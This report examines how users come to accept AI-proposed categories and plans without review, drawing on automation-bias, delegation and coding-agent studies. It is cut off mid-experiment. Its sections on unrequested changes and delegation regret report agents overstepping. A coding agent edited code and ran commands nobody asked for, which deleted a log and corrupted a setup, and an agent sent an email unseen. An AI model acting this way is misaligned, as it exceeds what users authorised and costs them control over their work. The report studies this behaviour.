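# How users come to accept AI-proposed designs, categories or plans without review

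## What it means to accept an AI proposal without review

AI systems often supply the structure of a piece of work as well as its content. A chatbot that sorts a dataset also picks the categories, and a coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) picks the layout of the program. In this report, a proposal is a design, set of categories or plan that an AI system puts forward and that later work would follow. Acceptance without review means that a proposal takes effect without the user having examined whether it suits the purpose. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people follow automated advice, mostly with single recommendations that were plainly right or wrong. Plans and categories have had much less attention.

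Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an AI assistant to make sense of 400 customer complaints. The assistant proposes seven categories (billing, delivery, product quality, customer service, website, returns and other). It also proposes a spreadsheet with one row per complaint and columns for date, customer, category, severity from 1 to 5 and a short summary. Its plan has four steps: remove duplicates, put each complaint in a category, count the complaints in each category, and write recommendations for the three largest categories.

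That reply contains at least nine choices the manager did not make:

- There are seven categories. Fifteen might have separated late parcels from lost ones.
- The categories roughly follow the shop's departments. Sorting by cause, or by what the customer wants done, would give a different picture of the same 400 messages.
- Each complaint gets one category, so a late parcel followed by a rude phone call counts once.
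- "Other" takes whatever fits nowhere else, which is where a new kind of problem would land.
- A row is a complaint and not a customer.
- Duplicates go. Somebody who wrote three times because nobody answered may look like a duplicate.
- Severity is a number that the assistant reads off the text, and angry customers write stronger text.
- Size stands for importance. Two reports of a charger catching fire will not make the top three.
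- The work is finished when the recommendations exist. Nobody answers the customers.

None of these is a mistake in itself, but any of them could be wrong for a particular purpose. If the manager wants to know which supplier to drop, the spreadsheet needs a supplier column, and it doesn't have one.

### From proposal to settled choice

The process starts when the assistant turns a vague request into something definite. "Make sense of these" could mean many things, and the assistant's reply settles on one. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on human oversight of AI agents, calls the distance between what someone wants, the plan and the actions that follow the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the intent or make a wrong assumption both in going from goal to plan and in going from plan to action.

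Then the user sees the proposal, or at least part of it. The seven names are on the screen, but the rule that a complaint gets only one of them isn't written anywhere, and the manager would have to infer it from the single category column. Even the visible parts take work to judge. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment on how people review AI-written plans, point out that reviewers have to ask whether the whole approach is appropriate, which is harder than verifying a result.

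Next the manager approves the proposal ("looks good, go ahead"), stays silent or builds on it. Silence counts as acceptance if the assistant carries on without waiting for an answer. Building on the proposal is the easiest kind of acceptance to overlook. When the manager asks for a chart of complaints by category and month, the categories are in use although nobody agreed to them. Later work then depends on the categories. The assistant labels all 400 complaints, the chart goes into a slide deck, and somebody compares next quarter's figures with this quarter's.

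Review could happen anywhere along this path, and the user's visible response is weak evidence of whether it did. A user may say "go ahead" after ten minutes of thought or without any, and a manager who says nothing may have read the categories closely and agreed with them.

### The basic terms, and where automation bias comes from

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, and underreliance is rejecting or needlessly correcting one that is sound. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied even if they felt wary. Both terms depend on whether the output is sound and suitable, not on whether the user reviewed it. Accepting the seven categories unread is not overreliance if they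 happen to suit the manager, but accepting unsuitable ones is, even if the manager read every word and missed the problem.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Anchoring is the tendency for the first value or structure people see to pull their later judgments toward it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies anchoring to people who oversee AI agents, who are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, so when an assistant proceeds unless someone stops it, its proposal is the default.

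Research on automation bias began in aviation. As cockpits gained more computers that monitored the instruments and advised the crew, psychologists working with NASA studied how this affected the crew's own monitoring. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five such studies, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. In a commission error, people follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or even when other instruments contradict it.

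In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the students without the aid. An aid can therefore raise average performance while introducing a new kind of mistake, which someone who looked only at the average would miss.

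In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in an airline-type cockpit. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking people whether they checked an AI proposal is therefore not a reliable way to find out if they did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of the same bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It is less clear how far this bias applies to the complaints, because a set of seven categories can't be true or false in the way that "the gauge is in the red zone" can. Ibrahim and colleagues think the usual measures don't work for open-ended tasks like this, because there is no right answer to score against. They would instead look at whether the user got what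 they wanted, which for a plan can take days or weeks to become clear.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Logs showing that users accept 98% of an assistant's proposals would not prove that nobody reads them. Some invented numbers illustrate why.

If 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and accepts the other 98%. Someone who approves every proposal without reading it has an acceptance rate only two percentage points higher. Someone who rejects one in fifty at random, also without reading, accepts 98% like the perfect reviewer, but on average lets through 19.6 of the 20 bad proposals.

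| Reviewer (invented) | Bad proposals rejected, of 20 | Sound proposals rejected, of 980 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Reads nothing, always accepts | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads nothing, rejects 1 in 50 at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% |
| Reads, slow to object | 15 | 98 | 88.7% |
| Reads, quick to object | 18 | 245 | 73.7% |

The two reviewers who do read look very different by acceptance rate. In fact they are equally good at telling bad proposals from sound ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory for cases like this, because it separates a person's ability to detect errors from their readiness to report them. Let *H* be the share of bad proposals a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of sound ones. Convert each to a z-score (its position on a normal curve,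 in standard deviations) and subtract:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

For the slow objector, *H* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.10, so $z(H) - z(F)$ is 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.956. For the quick one, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.25, which also gives 1.956. Their thresholds for objecting, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, differ: about +0.30 for the slow objector and −0.30 for the quick one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same distinction to argue that people can perform equally well overall with two AI systems and still make different errors.

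Which threshold is better depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best one (they work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills). In plainer notation:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{bad})} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{leave alone}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{catch}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

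*V* is the value of getting a case right, and *C* is the loss from getting it wrong. β* is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the proposal is bad than if it is sound before objecting is worthwhile. With 980 sound proposals and 20 bad ones, the first fraction is 49. If the stakes are equal on both sides, a sensible reviewer needs evidence at 49 to 1 before objecting, and will accept nearly everything. If the stakes in a bad proposal are 49 times those in a sound one, the required ratio falls to 1 to 1. A good reviewer should therefore have a high acceptance rate when bad proposals are rare and low-stakes. This applies to any measured approval rate for an agent's plans or commands.

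Acceptance is also ambiguous because people may accept a proposal that they would have chosen themselves. Experimenters usually deal with this by asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used this order. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptances only where the person and the AI disagreed, and counts them separately for correct and incorrect advice. This method works well for diagnoses and quiz questions but poorly for the complaints, because the manager had no categories in mind before turning to the assistant, so there is no first answer to compare with.

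### Seeded errors

Filling in a table like the one above requires knowing which proposals are bad. In ordinary work nobody knows, or they would have fixed them. Bad proposals can also be too rare for every participant to see one. If 2% of proposals are bad and each person in a study sees 40, a given person has a 45% chance of never seeing a bad one. Researchers therefore plant faults, called seeded errors, and see who catches them.

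*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a clear case from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones, a drop that an acceptance rate alone could not have shown.

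Planting an error in a plan takes more care than planting one in a score. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained one fault each: an incorrect step, a missing step, or padding with irrelevant steps. The task with the incorrect step was to analyze user reviews of a productivity app, which is close to the manager's problem. The researchers repeated each fault in the draft so that readers could not find it just by comparing the draft with the plan. When Peh and colleagues instructed their model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planted error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

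The detection rates from such studies should be treated with some caution. Fault rates of 12 in 40 suggestions or three in five plans are far higher than the 2% in the invented example, and people who keep running into faults presumably start looking for them, which would raise detection. But faults that researchers design may be subtler than those that occur naturally, which would lower it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

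A study that counts only the catches has a more basic flaw, because someone who rejects every proposal catches every flawed one. Peh and colleagues say that candidates in their own test must lose credit for wrongly changing correct content, or the scoring rewards suspicion. For the same reason, Ghosh and colleagues left two of their five plans sound and scored a needless rejection as underreliance. But of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only 8 measured underreliance, while 13 measured overreliance.

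Failing to take up correct AI advice gets less attention than accepting wrong advice, but it can be the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to take up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Those percentages have different bases, so the comparison is rough.

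Another concern with plans is that the researcher decides which ones count as sound. A participant who objects to a plan with no seeded errors may have a good reason, but is still counted as underreliant.

### When skipping the review makes sense

Checking a proposal can take more time than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is bad, *d* the chance that a check would catch the fault, *L* the time lost if nobody catches it and *C* the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average when $p \cdot d \cdot L > C$. Suppose that 2% of proposals are bad and that a ten-minute check catches 75% of faults. Then checking saves time only if an uncaught fault would lead to more than 10 / (0.02 × 0.75), or about 667 minutes, of rework, which is roughly eleven hours. The threshold is higher if time lost to false alarms is included.

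People already seem to make a rough version of this calculation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses an account from behavioural economics in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. One of its examples is that people rarely pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

Checking the order of the spreadsheet columns is not worth ten minutes of the manager's time. Checking the rule that only the three largest categories get recommendations probably is, because of the chargers, and the loss there would fall mostly on customers who have no say in how carefully anyone reads the plan. But the manager can weigh only the choices they have noticed. If they knowingly leave the columns to the assistant, they have decided where to direct their attention. They never saw the one-category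 rule as a choice, so nobody has estimated *p* or *L* for it.

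## Decisions the user handed over and decisions the user did not

Leaving the order of the spreadsheet columns to the assistant is delegated acceptance, because the user knowingly gave the AI that choice and decided not to review it. The one-category rule is undelegated acceptance, in which the AI's choice stands even though the user never handed it over, usually because the user did not see that there was a choice.

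Someone who delegates too freely may need a reason to look more closely, but telling people to read carefully won't help them notice a rule that isn't shown on the screen.

### Four ways to end up with the same spreadsheet

If the manager writes "use whatever columns you like", they have plainly delegated the choice of columns. They have also taken the risk that the missing supplier column will cause trouble later, though perhaps without knowing how big that risk is.

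Suppose a manager writes "suggest some categories and I'll check them", goes into a meeting, and next asks for a chart without having checked the categories. The manager knew there was a choice and meant to make it, so the acceptance is undelegated. If the manager instead decided at some point that the categories would do and dropped the check on purpose, the acceptance is delegated. Nobody could tell from the conversation which happened. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of developers working with a coding agent, lists "deferring thought for later" as a programmer activity, meaning that the programmer accepts a suggestion without verifying it but plans to verify it afterwards.

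A choice can also come bundled with something the user did ask for. The manager wanted a spreadsheet, and it came with a severity score. The score is in plain view, but approving the spreadsheet also approves the score, and the manager may never have considered whether severity should be scored from the text. Removing duplicates is bundled in the same way, as the first step of a plan whose last step is the one the manager cares about. Most of these choices are undelegated, although a manager who looked at the severity column and didn't mind either way has delegated that one.

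Finally, there are the choices that the manager never saw as choices, such as the one-category rule.

A single reply from an assistant can contain all four. A user may approve both the columns and the rule with one "go ahead" and say afterwards "I left that to the AI", when they had left only the columns to it.

### Formal and real authority

The manager can reject anything the assistant proposes, but how much control that gives them depends on what they know. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). As Park (2026) summarizes their point in *Behavioural feasible set*, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. For example, a board that must approve every new factory but knows nothing about factories will build what its engineers recommend.

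A user who can't tell sound proposals from bad ones can do no better than the earlier reviewer who rejected proposals at random. If 980 proposals are sound and 20 are bad, this user does better by accepting every proposal, unless accepting a bad one does at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. A user who accepts everything still has the right to decide, but all of the assistant's proposals take effect.

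The assistant has processed all 400 complaints, and the manager has perhaps read a dozen. But the manager knows that the shop is about to drop a supplier, which no complaint mentions. The assistant's seven categories are already on the screen, while the manager's knowledge affects the result only if the manager thinks to bring it up.

Park applies the distinction to companies that use AI for management decisions, and argues that a system that chooses which options managers see and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. This can be acceptable. Park cites a 2002 result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. If the assistant interprets "making sense" of complaints much as the manager does, a manager who knows little gives up little by delegating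 the task.

Park also thinks the company that trained the model holds some of the authority. One experiment compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model toward values such as safety and honesty. In 20 two-option business scenarios, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. So a manager who objects may still get the same recommendation. But these scenarios involved matters like physical safety and honesty. An assistant asked for fifteen categories instead of seven will presumably supply fifteen.

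### The delegation envelope

A veto comes after the proposal. Users can also settle in advance what an agent may do without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of such actions a delegation envelope. An action is inside the envelope if it passes four tests: it fits the task, it rests on information that the agent is allowed to use, it follows a permitted method, and somebody has given the agent the authority for it. In slightly simplified notation:

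$$D(K) = \{\, a \in A : F(a) \land I(a) \land M(a) \land P(a) \,\}$$

$D$ is the envelope, $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent, and $K$ is the written terms of the task. $F$, $I$, $M$ and $P$ are the four tests in the order just given, and $\land$ means "and", so an action that fails any one test is outside the envelope. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and has to ask at the edge. If an action is outside, the agent has to refer the matter to someone or leave it alone.

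In Armesto and Kolb's worked case, an employee makes the request, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Under the terms, the new flight must arrive before the meeting starts. The agent must use the current travel policy and seat availability data less than 15 minutes old. It must look up the booking and check the policy before searching for alternatives. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200.

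Suppose the agent finds a domestic flight in the same cabin that lands in time and costs 140 more. It may place a hold on that fare and draft a message to the traveler, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. If the flight costs 260 more, the authority test fails and the agent has to refer the decision to someone. If it costs 140 more but the agent relied on last year's travel policy, the evidence test fails, however good the flight is. If it costs 195 more, which is near the cap, Armesto and Kolb would have the agent ask.

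Often an agent can't be certain that an action passes all four tests. For this Armesto and Kolb define a second version, which requires enough confidence for the stakes:

$$\Pr\left[\, a \in D(K) \mid h \,\right] \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

The left side is the probability that the action passes all four tests, $h$ is the history of the interaction, $R(a)$ is how serious the action is, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as seriousness rises. If, for illustration, the threshold is 0.80 for drafting an email and 0.99 for sending it, an agent that is 95% sure each action passes may draft the email but not send it.

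A plan can also be unacceptable even when each of its steps is allowed. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid them to do both in one transaction. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for the whole sequence. The complaints plan would need one too. Removing duplicates and counting complaints are each harmless alone, but a count made after duplicates are removed may understate the problems that made customers write three times.

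The envelope is a conceptual proposal, and Armesto and Kolb have not tested it on a working system. It does at least give delegated acceptance a clear boundary, because somebody handed over everything inside it. They also argue that writing the terms down reveals unresolved questions. If the meeting time is missing, for example, the agent has to ask for it. But that only works for fields that somebody thought to include. An envelope for the complaints would need a line on whether a complaint may have several categories, and a manager who thinks to write that line has already noticed the choice. Treating everything unlisted as outside the envelope would solve this in theory, but the agent would then stop every few minutes.

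### Who decides what in coding sessions

Most users write no such terms, so the division of decisions emerges as they work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division in about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

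On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

The 70% depends on how the model credits approvals. When Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes", is that the user's decision or Claude's? The report's main text does not say (the exact instructions to the model are in a separate appendix). If it counts as Claude's, people came up with the 70% themselves. If it counts as the user's, the 70% includes plans that users approved, possibly unread. Let *a* be the share of the users' planning decisions that were only approvals of something Claude had proposed. The share that people originated is then

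$$0.70 \times (1 - a)$$

which is 49% if *a* is 0.3 and 35% if *a* is 0.5. The 70% is therefore best read as a ceiling on the planning that people originated. It does not measure how much of the planning they examined.

A model that reads a transcript can list only the decisions it recognizes. In the complaints conversation, it would find seven category names but nothing about whether a complaint can belong to two categories. The count probably most often omits the choices that users are least likely to notice, which would make the users' share of the decisions look larger than it is.

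The figures also don't separate the choices users delegated from those they didn't. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, and users surely meant to hand over many of them, since people use coding agents largely to avoid choices such as which files to edit. Other decisions may have mattered to the user. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, but in an office where everyone knows only Python, that choice determines whether anyone there can repair the program later.

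The complaints example also shows how far one session can be from the average. At least three of the assistant's nine choices were planning decisions by Anthropic's definition. Grouping by department and using size to measure importance were choices of approach, and stopping once the recommendations existed was a choice about what counts as done. The manager made only one planning decision, which was to have somebody look at the complaints.

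In some coding sessions too, Claude makes most of the planning decisions, and these sessions tend to involve more unsupervised work. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions after each user message, compared with about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Anthropic left out sessions in which a user gives one instruction and the agent runs to the end, as well as use through other companies' programming tools. Users probably make a smaller share of the decisions there, because much of this use is automated and a user who sends a single instruction has little chance to make later decisions.

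### Changes that nobody asked for

Choices the user did not hand over are easier to observe when the agent does something entirely outside the request. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 professional developers, all recruited from Microsoft, work on 33 open bugs and feature requests in software they had contributed to before. The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, and sent it 269 prompts. About half asked for code changes. The others asked, for example, how existing code worked.

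The agent changed the code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. This happened roughly 50 times, or between two and three times per developer in sessions of about an hour.

Not all of the developers minded the unrequested changes. One said that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another rejected the agent's change and wrote a new prompt telling it to make only the change requested. The 38% measures only how often the agent went beyond the request, because Kumar and colleagues don't report how many of the unrequested changes ended up in the code. The developers rejected the agent's code only 10% of the time, but that number is hard to interpret because they usually dealt with bad code by asking for corrections. About half of their requests for code were corrections to something the agent had already written.

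Unrequested commands caused more damage than unrequested edits. Developers can review and undo an edit, but a command to the operating system may make permanent changes. The agent ran commands after 10% of the prompts that had not asked for any. While one developer was reading a test log, the agent started new tests, which deleted the log. Another had to give up on a bug after a long series of commands corrupted the setup. Developers stopped the agent early almost three times as often when its response included commands (61% against 21%). Kumar and colleagues put the overall stopping rate at 11% of prompts, which is lower than both figures, so it must be calculated on a different base.

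The study dates from early 2025, when most of the developers were new to such agents, and its agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The 38% is therefore not a reliable estimate for current agents. The mixed reactions are probably more durable, because they depend on what each developer wanted. They also show that developers can welcome actions they didn't request.

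### Delegation regret

Conversely, people sometimes object when an agent does what they asked. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The average ratings for three of those questions appear here.

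| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task. Most of them also thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it delegation regret when a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but still regrets that it acted without explicit authorization.

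High stakes alone don't seem to make users want to be asked first. The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment, yet students least wanted to be asked first there. In that task the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before doing anything. The email went to another person and nobody could take it back. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that this combination matters, but note that the two tasks also differ in several other ways and that their study design can't separate the effects.

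Delegating an action does not necessarily delegate the choices that go into it. In the email task, one student acknowledged that sending was part of the assignment but still wanted a check before the email went out, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student's concern was with the contents. The agent had treated permission to send an email as permission to send this particular one, with details the student had never seen.

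The schedule task is a clearer example. The agent produced a useful schedule but also saved it as a file, which the task had not called for. The file surprised 8 of the 20 students, one of whom noted that the agent had "failed to mention" it. An extra file does little harm, and the students who objected did so mostly because the agent had not told them about it.

The students' regret may have been weaker than their answers suggest. They were asked about the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, so someone was likely to mention the missing preview. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the unease may have been about quality. None of the students had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent before, and people who have let an agent send their emails for months may feel differently.

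Users also feel delegation regret only if they find out what the agent did. The students saw that the email had gone out and that the file was there. A manager who never learns about the one-category rule can't regret it, so the number of complaints about an agent is a poor guide to how many choices it made that its users never handed over.

### Does a broad request hand over every detail?

Perhaps the manager delegated all nine choices by asking vaguely. Someone who orders lunch for thirty from a caterer leaves the napkins to the caterer and can't complain about their color later. "Make sense of these" is a similar request. The manager could have been more specific, and an assistant has to settle some details itself, because nobody can list them all in advance and an assistant that asked about each one would be useless.

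People leave details open on purpose, with human colleagues as well as with AI. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers supplied their own expert knowledge in 49% of prompts requesting new code and 65% of prompts requesting a correction. Kumar and colleagues compare these developers to good engineering managers, who leave the implementation to the engineer and give feedback when needed. But the developers expected to see and correct the result, so leaving details open for a first attempt did not mean agreeing in advance to whatever came back. Few people say they want to hand over everything. Of the 64 students who answered Pochampally and colleagues' recruitment survey, 6% preferred full delegation, 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system, and 33% preferred mostly manual control.

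Delegating a task doesn't necessarily delegate every detail, because some details decide the outcome. Someone who orders lunch leaves the napkins to the caterer, but hasn't agreed to peanuts in every dish. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from programming. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether a blind person's screen reader can handle the new screen. A developer then approves the whole change, possibly without anyone having made any of these choices deliberately. It would be odd to say that by asking for a feature, the developer delegated the decision about how long to keep users' data.

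The complaints show how much a small rule can matter. Suppose the assistant's count comes out like this (the figures are invented):

| Category | One category per complaint | Several categories allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 120 | 120 |
| Product quality | 80 | 80 |
| Billing | 70 | 70 |
| Customer service | 45 | 95 |
| Website | 40 | 40 |
| Returns | 30 | 30 |
| Other | 15 | 15 |

In the right-hand column, 50 of the 120 delivery complaints also count under customer service, because they mention an unhelpful phone call as well as a late parcel. The plan was to write recommendations for the three largest categories. Billing ranks third if each complaint gets one category, but if complaints can have several, customer service moves up to second and billing drops out of the top three. A rule that the manager never saw would therefore determine whether the shop fixes its invoices or retrains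 its phone staff.

A rough test is whether changing the detail changes the conclusion. Reordering the columns doesn't, so it's fair to treat a broad request as covering their order. Allowing several categories changes what the shop does next, so a broad request shouldn't count as settling whether to allow them.

The test can be hard to apply because whether a detail matters often depends on a purpose that only the user knows. A missing supplier column is harmless unless the manager wants to drop a supplier, and the assistant can't tell whether she does from a request to "make sense of these". A choice may also start to matter only months later, when someone compares two quarters. The assistant could ask about every detail that might matter, or state its assumptions and carry on, but both require some of the user's attention.

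Asking users afterwards whether they meant to delegate a decision doesn't settle it either, because their answer tends to depend on how things turned out. A manager whose phone staff turn out to be the problem will say they would have wanted to know about the rule, while one whose report went down well will say they were happy to leave it to the assistant. The wording of the request is no better evidence. One of Kumar and colleagues' developers was pleased with a change they hadn't requested, and one of Pochampally and colleagues' students objected to an email they had requested.

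Some choices are not the user's to hand over. Armesto and Kolb therefore treat authority as a separate test, because an action can fit the task and still need approval from someone other than the person who asked for it. For example, a developer may be content to let an agent decide how long an app keeps personal data, but if the company's privacy officer is supposed to decide that, the developer's consent doesn't delegate the choice.

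## How the first proposed structure shapes what people consider

A manager who is free to reject the AI's seven complaint categories may still think in them. By the time the manager has to approve anything, the categories have already affected which problems the manager notices in the complaints, and so what the manager might object to.

### Ten complaints sorted two ways

Here are ten invented complaints to the online shop, sorted by department (as the assistant did it) and then by cause.

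| | Complaint | By department | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parcel came nine days late | Delivery | Courier error |
| 2 | Courier left parcel in the rain | Delivery | Courier error |
| 3 | Parcel went to an old address, which the customer had changed online | Delivery | Online change not passed on |
| 4 | Order arrived although the customer had cancelled it online | Delivery | Online change not passed on |
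| 5 | Shop charged for an order cancelled online | Billing | Online change not passed on |
| 6 | Invoice shows a company name that the customer had updated online | Billing | Online change not passed on |
| 7 | Kettle leaks | Product quality | Faulty item |
| 8 | Lamp switch doesn't work | Product quality | Faulty item |
| 9 | Exchange came in the wrong size, after the customer had corrected the size online | Returns | Online change not passed on |
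| 10 | Website crashes at payment | Website | Website fault |

Grouping the ten complaints by department puts delivery first, with four, and makes the courier the obvious thing to fix. Grouping them by cause attributes two to the courier and five to changes customers made online that never reached the staff who needed them. A manager who saw the first set of counts might replace the courier, which would prevent two complaints at most. The same manager would respond to the second set by repairing the link between the website and the order system, which could prevent five.

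Every label in both columns is correct, so a colleague who checked all ten against the original messages would find nothing to change. That check wouldn't show whether the categories themselves were a good choice. The first set is better for some purposes, such as deciding how many people to put on the billing desk. The second set also requires somebody to work out the causes, which customers often don't know.

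### How the narrowing happens

The choice of categories determines which patterns people notice. When the complaints are sorted by department, the five about online changes are spread across delivery, billing and returns, so nobody sees them as a group. The manager could still find the pattern by reading all 400 messages, but used the assistant to avoid doing that.

People also describe the problem in the categories' terms. Once complaint 4 is labelled a "delivery" complaint, the natural next questions are about delivery, such as which courier, region and days of the week are involved. The assistant can answer all of these well, and the answers will look like progress, even though the mistake was sending the parcel at all.

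Once a set of categories has been proposed, the user's task changes from inventing categories to judging the proposed ones. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. People tended to start from their own memories, then break off to read the suggestion and decide whether they agreed with it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. Another accepted suggestions because they "didn't contradict" what the writer was going to say.

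Checking whether anything is wrong with the seven proposed categories is much easier than deciding how to divide up the complaints, and dozens of different sets would pass that check, including both of the sets above. The comparison with the writers is inexact, because their suggestions appeared in the middle of a thought and several of them found this hard to ignore, while the manager can choose when to read a list in a chat reply.

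A proposal can also widen what people consider. Park lists this as an attraction of AI for managers, because a system can suggest options that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find. For example, a manager who would have thought of three categories alone might be offered seven. Whether a proposal narrows or widens someone's thinking therefore depends on what they would have considered without it, so measuring the effect requires a comparison with people who had no AI proposal.

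### Anchoring, defaults and design fixation

If the manager has seen the seven categories and is then asked how many there should be, they might say eight, where someone who hadn't seen them might say fifteen. This effect is called anchoring. If the manager says nothing and the assistant goes ahead, the number stays at seven by default. The manager might also dislike the list and write a new one from scratch, but still have one category per department. This is an example of design fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of an example one has seen. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) notes that fixation can happen even when designers have been encouraged to avoid copying the example.

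*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes fixation to memory. Seeing an example makes its surface features easy to recall, so designers think of those features first when they look for ideas. They then converge on how the example looks and may miss what made it work.

A remedy for one of these effects may do nothing for another. Requiring the manager to tick each category before the assistant continues would remove the default, but the manager would still see the seven names.

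Forming their own view first may not fully protect people from being swayed by an AI's proposal. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, they switched in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. This isn't anchoring in the strict sense, because the AI's answer came second. A manager who drafts five categories and then sees the assistant's seven may likewise switch to the assistant's.

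### When people see the AI's labels first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the clearest measurement with text labels. The preregistered experiment used 410 online workers, each in only one condition. In the main part, people labelled 200 quotes from group conversations held in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. They chose from 20 labels that community workers had drawn up earlier, and could give a quote several labels or none. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

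One group saw only the quote. A second also saw a line of labels suggested by GPT-4. A third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form.

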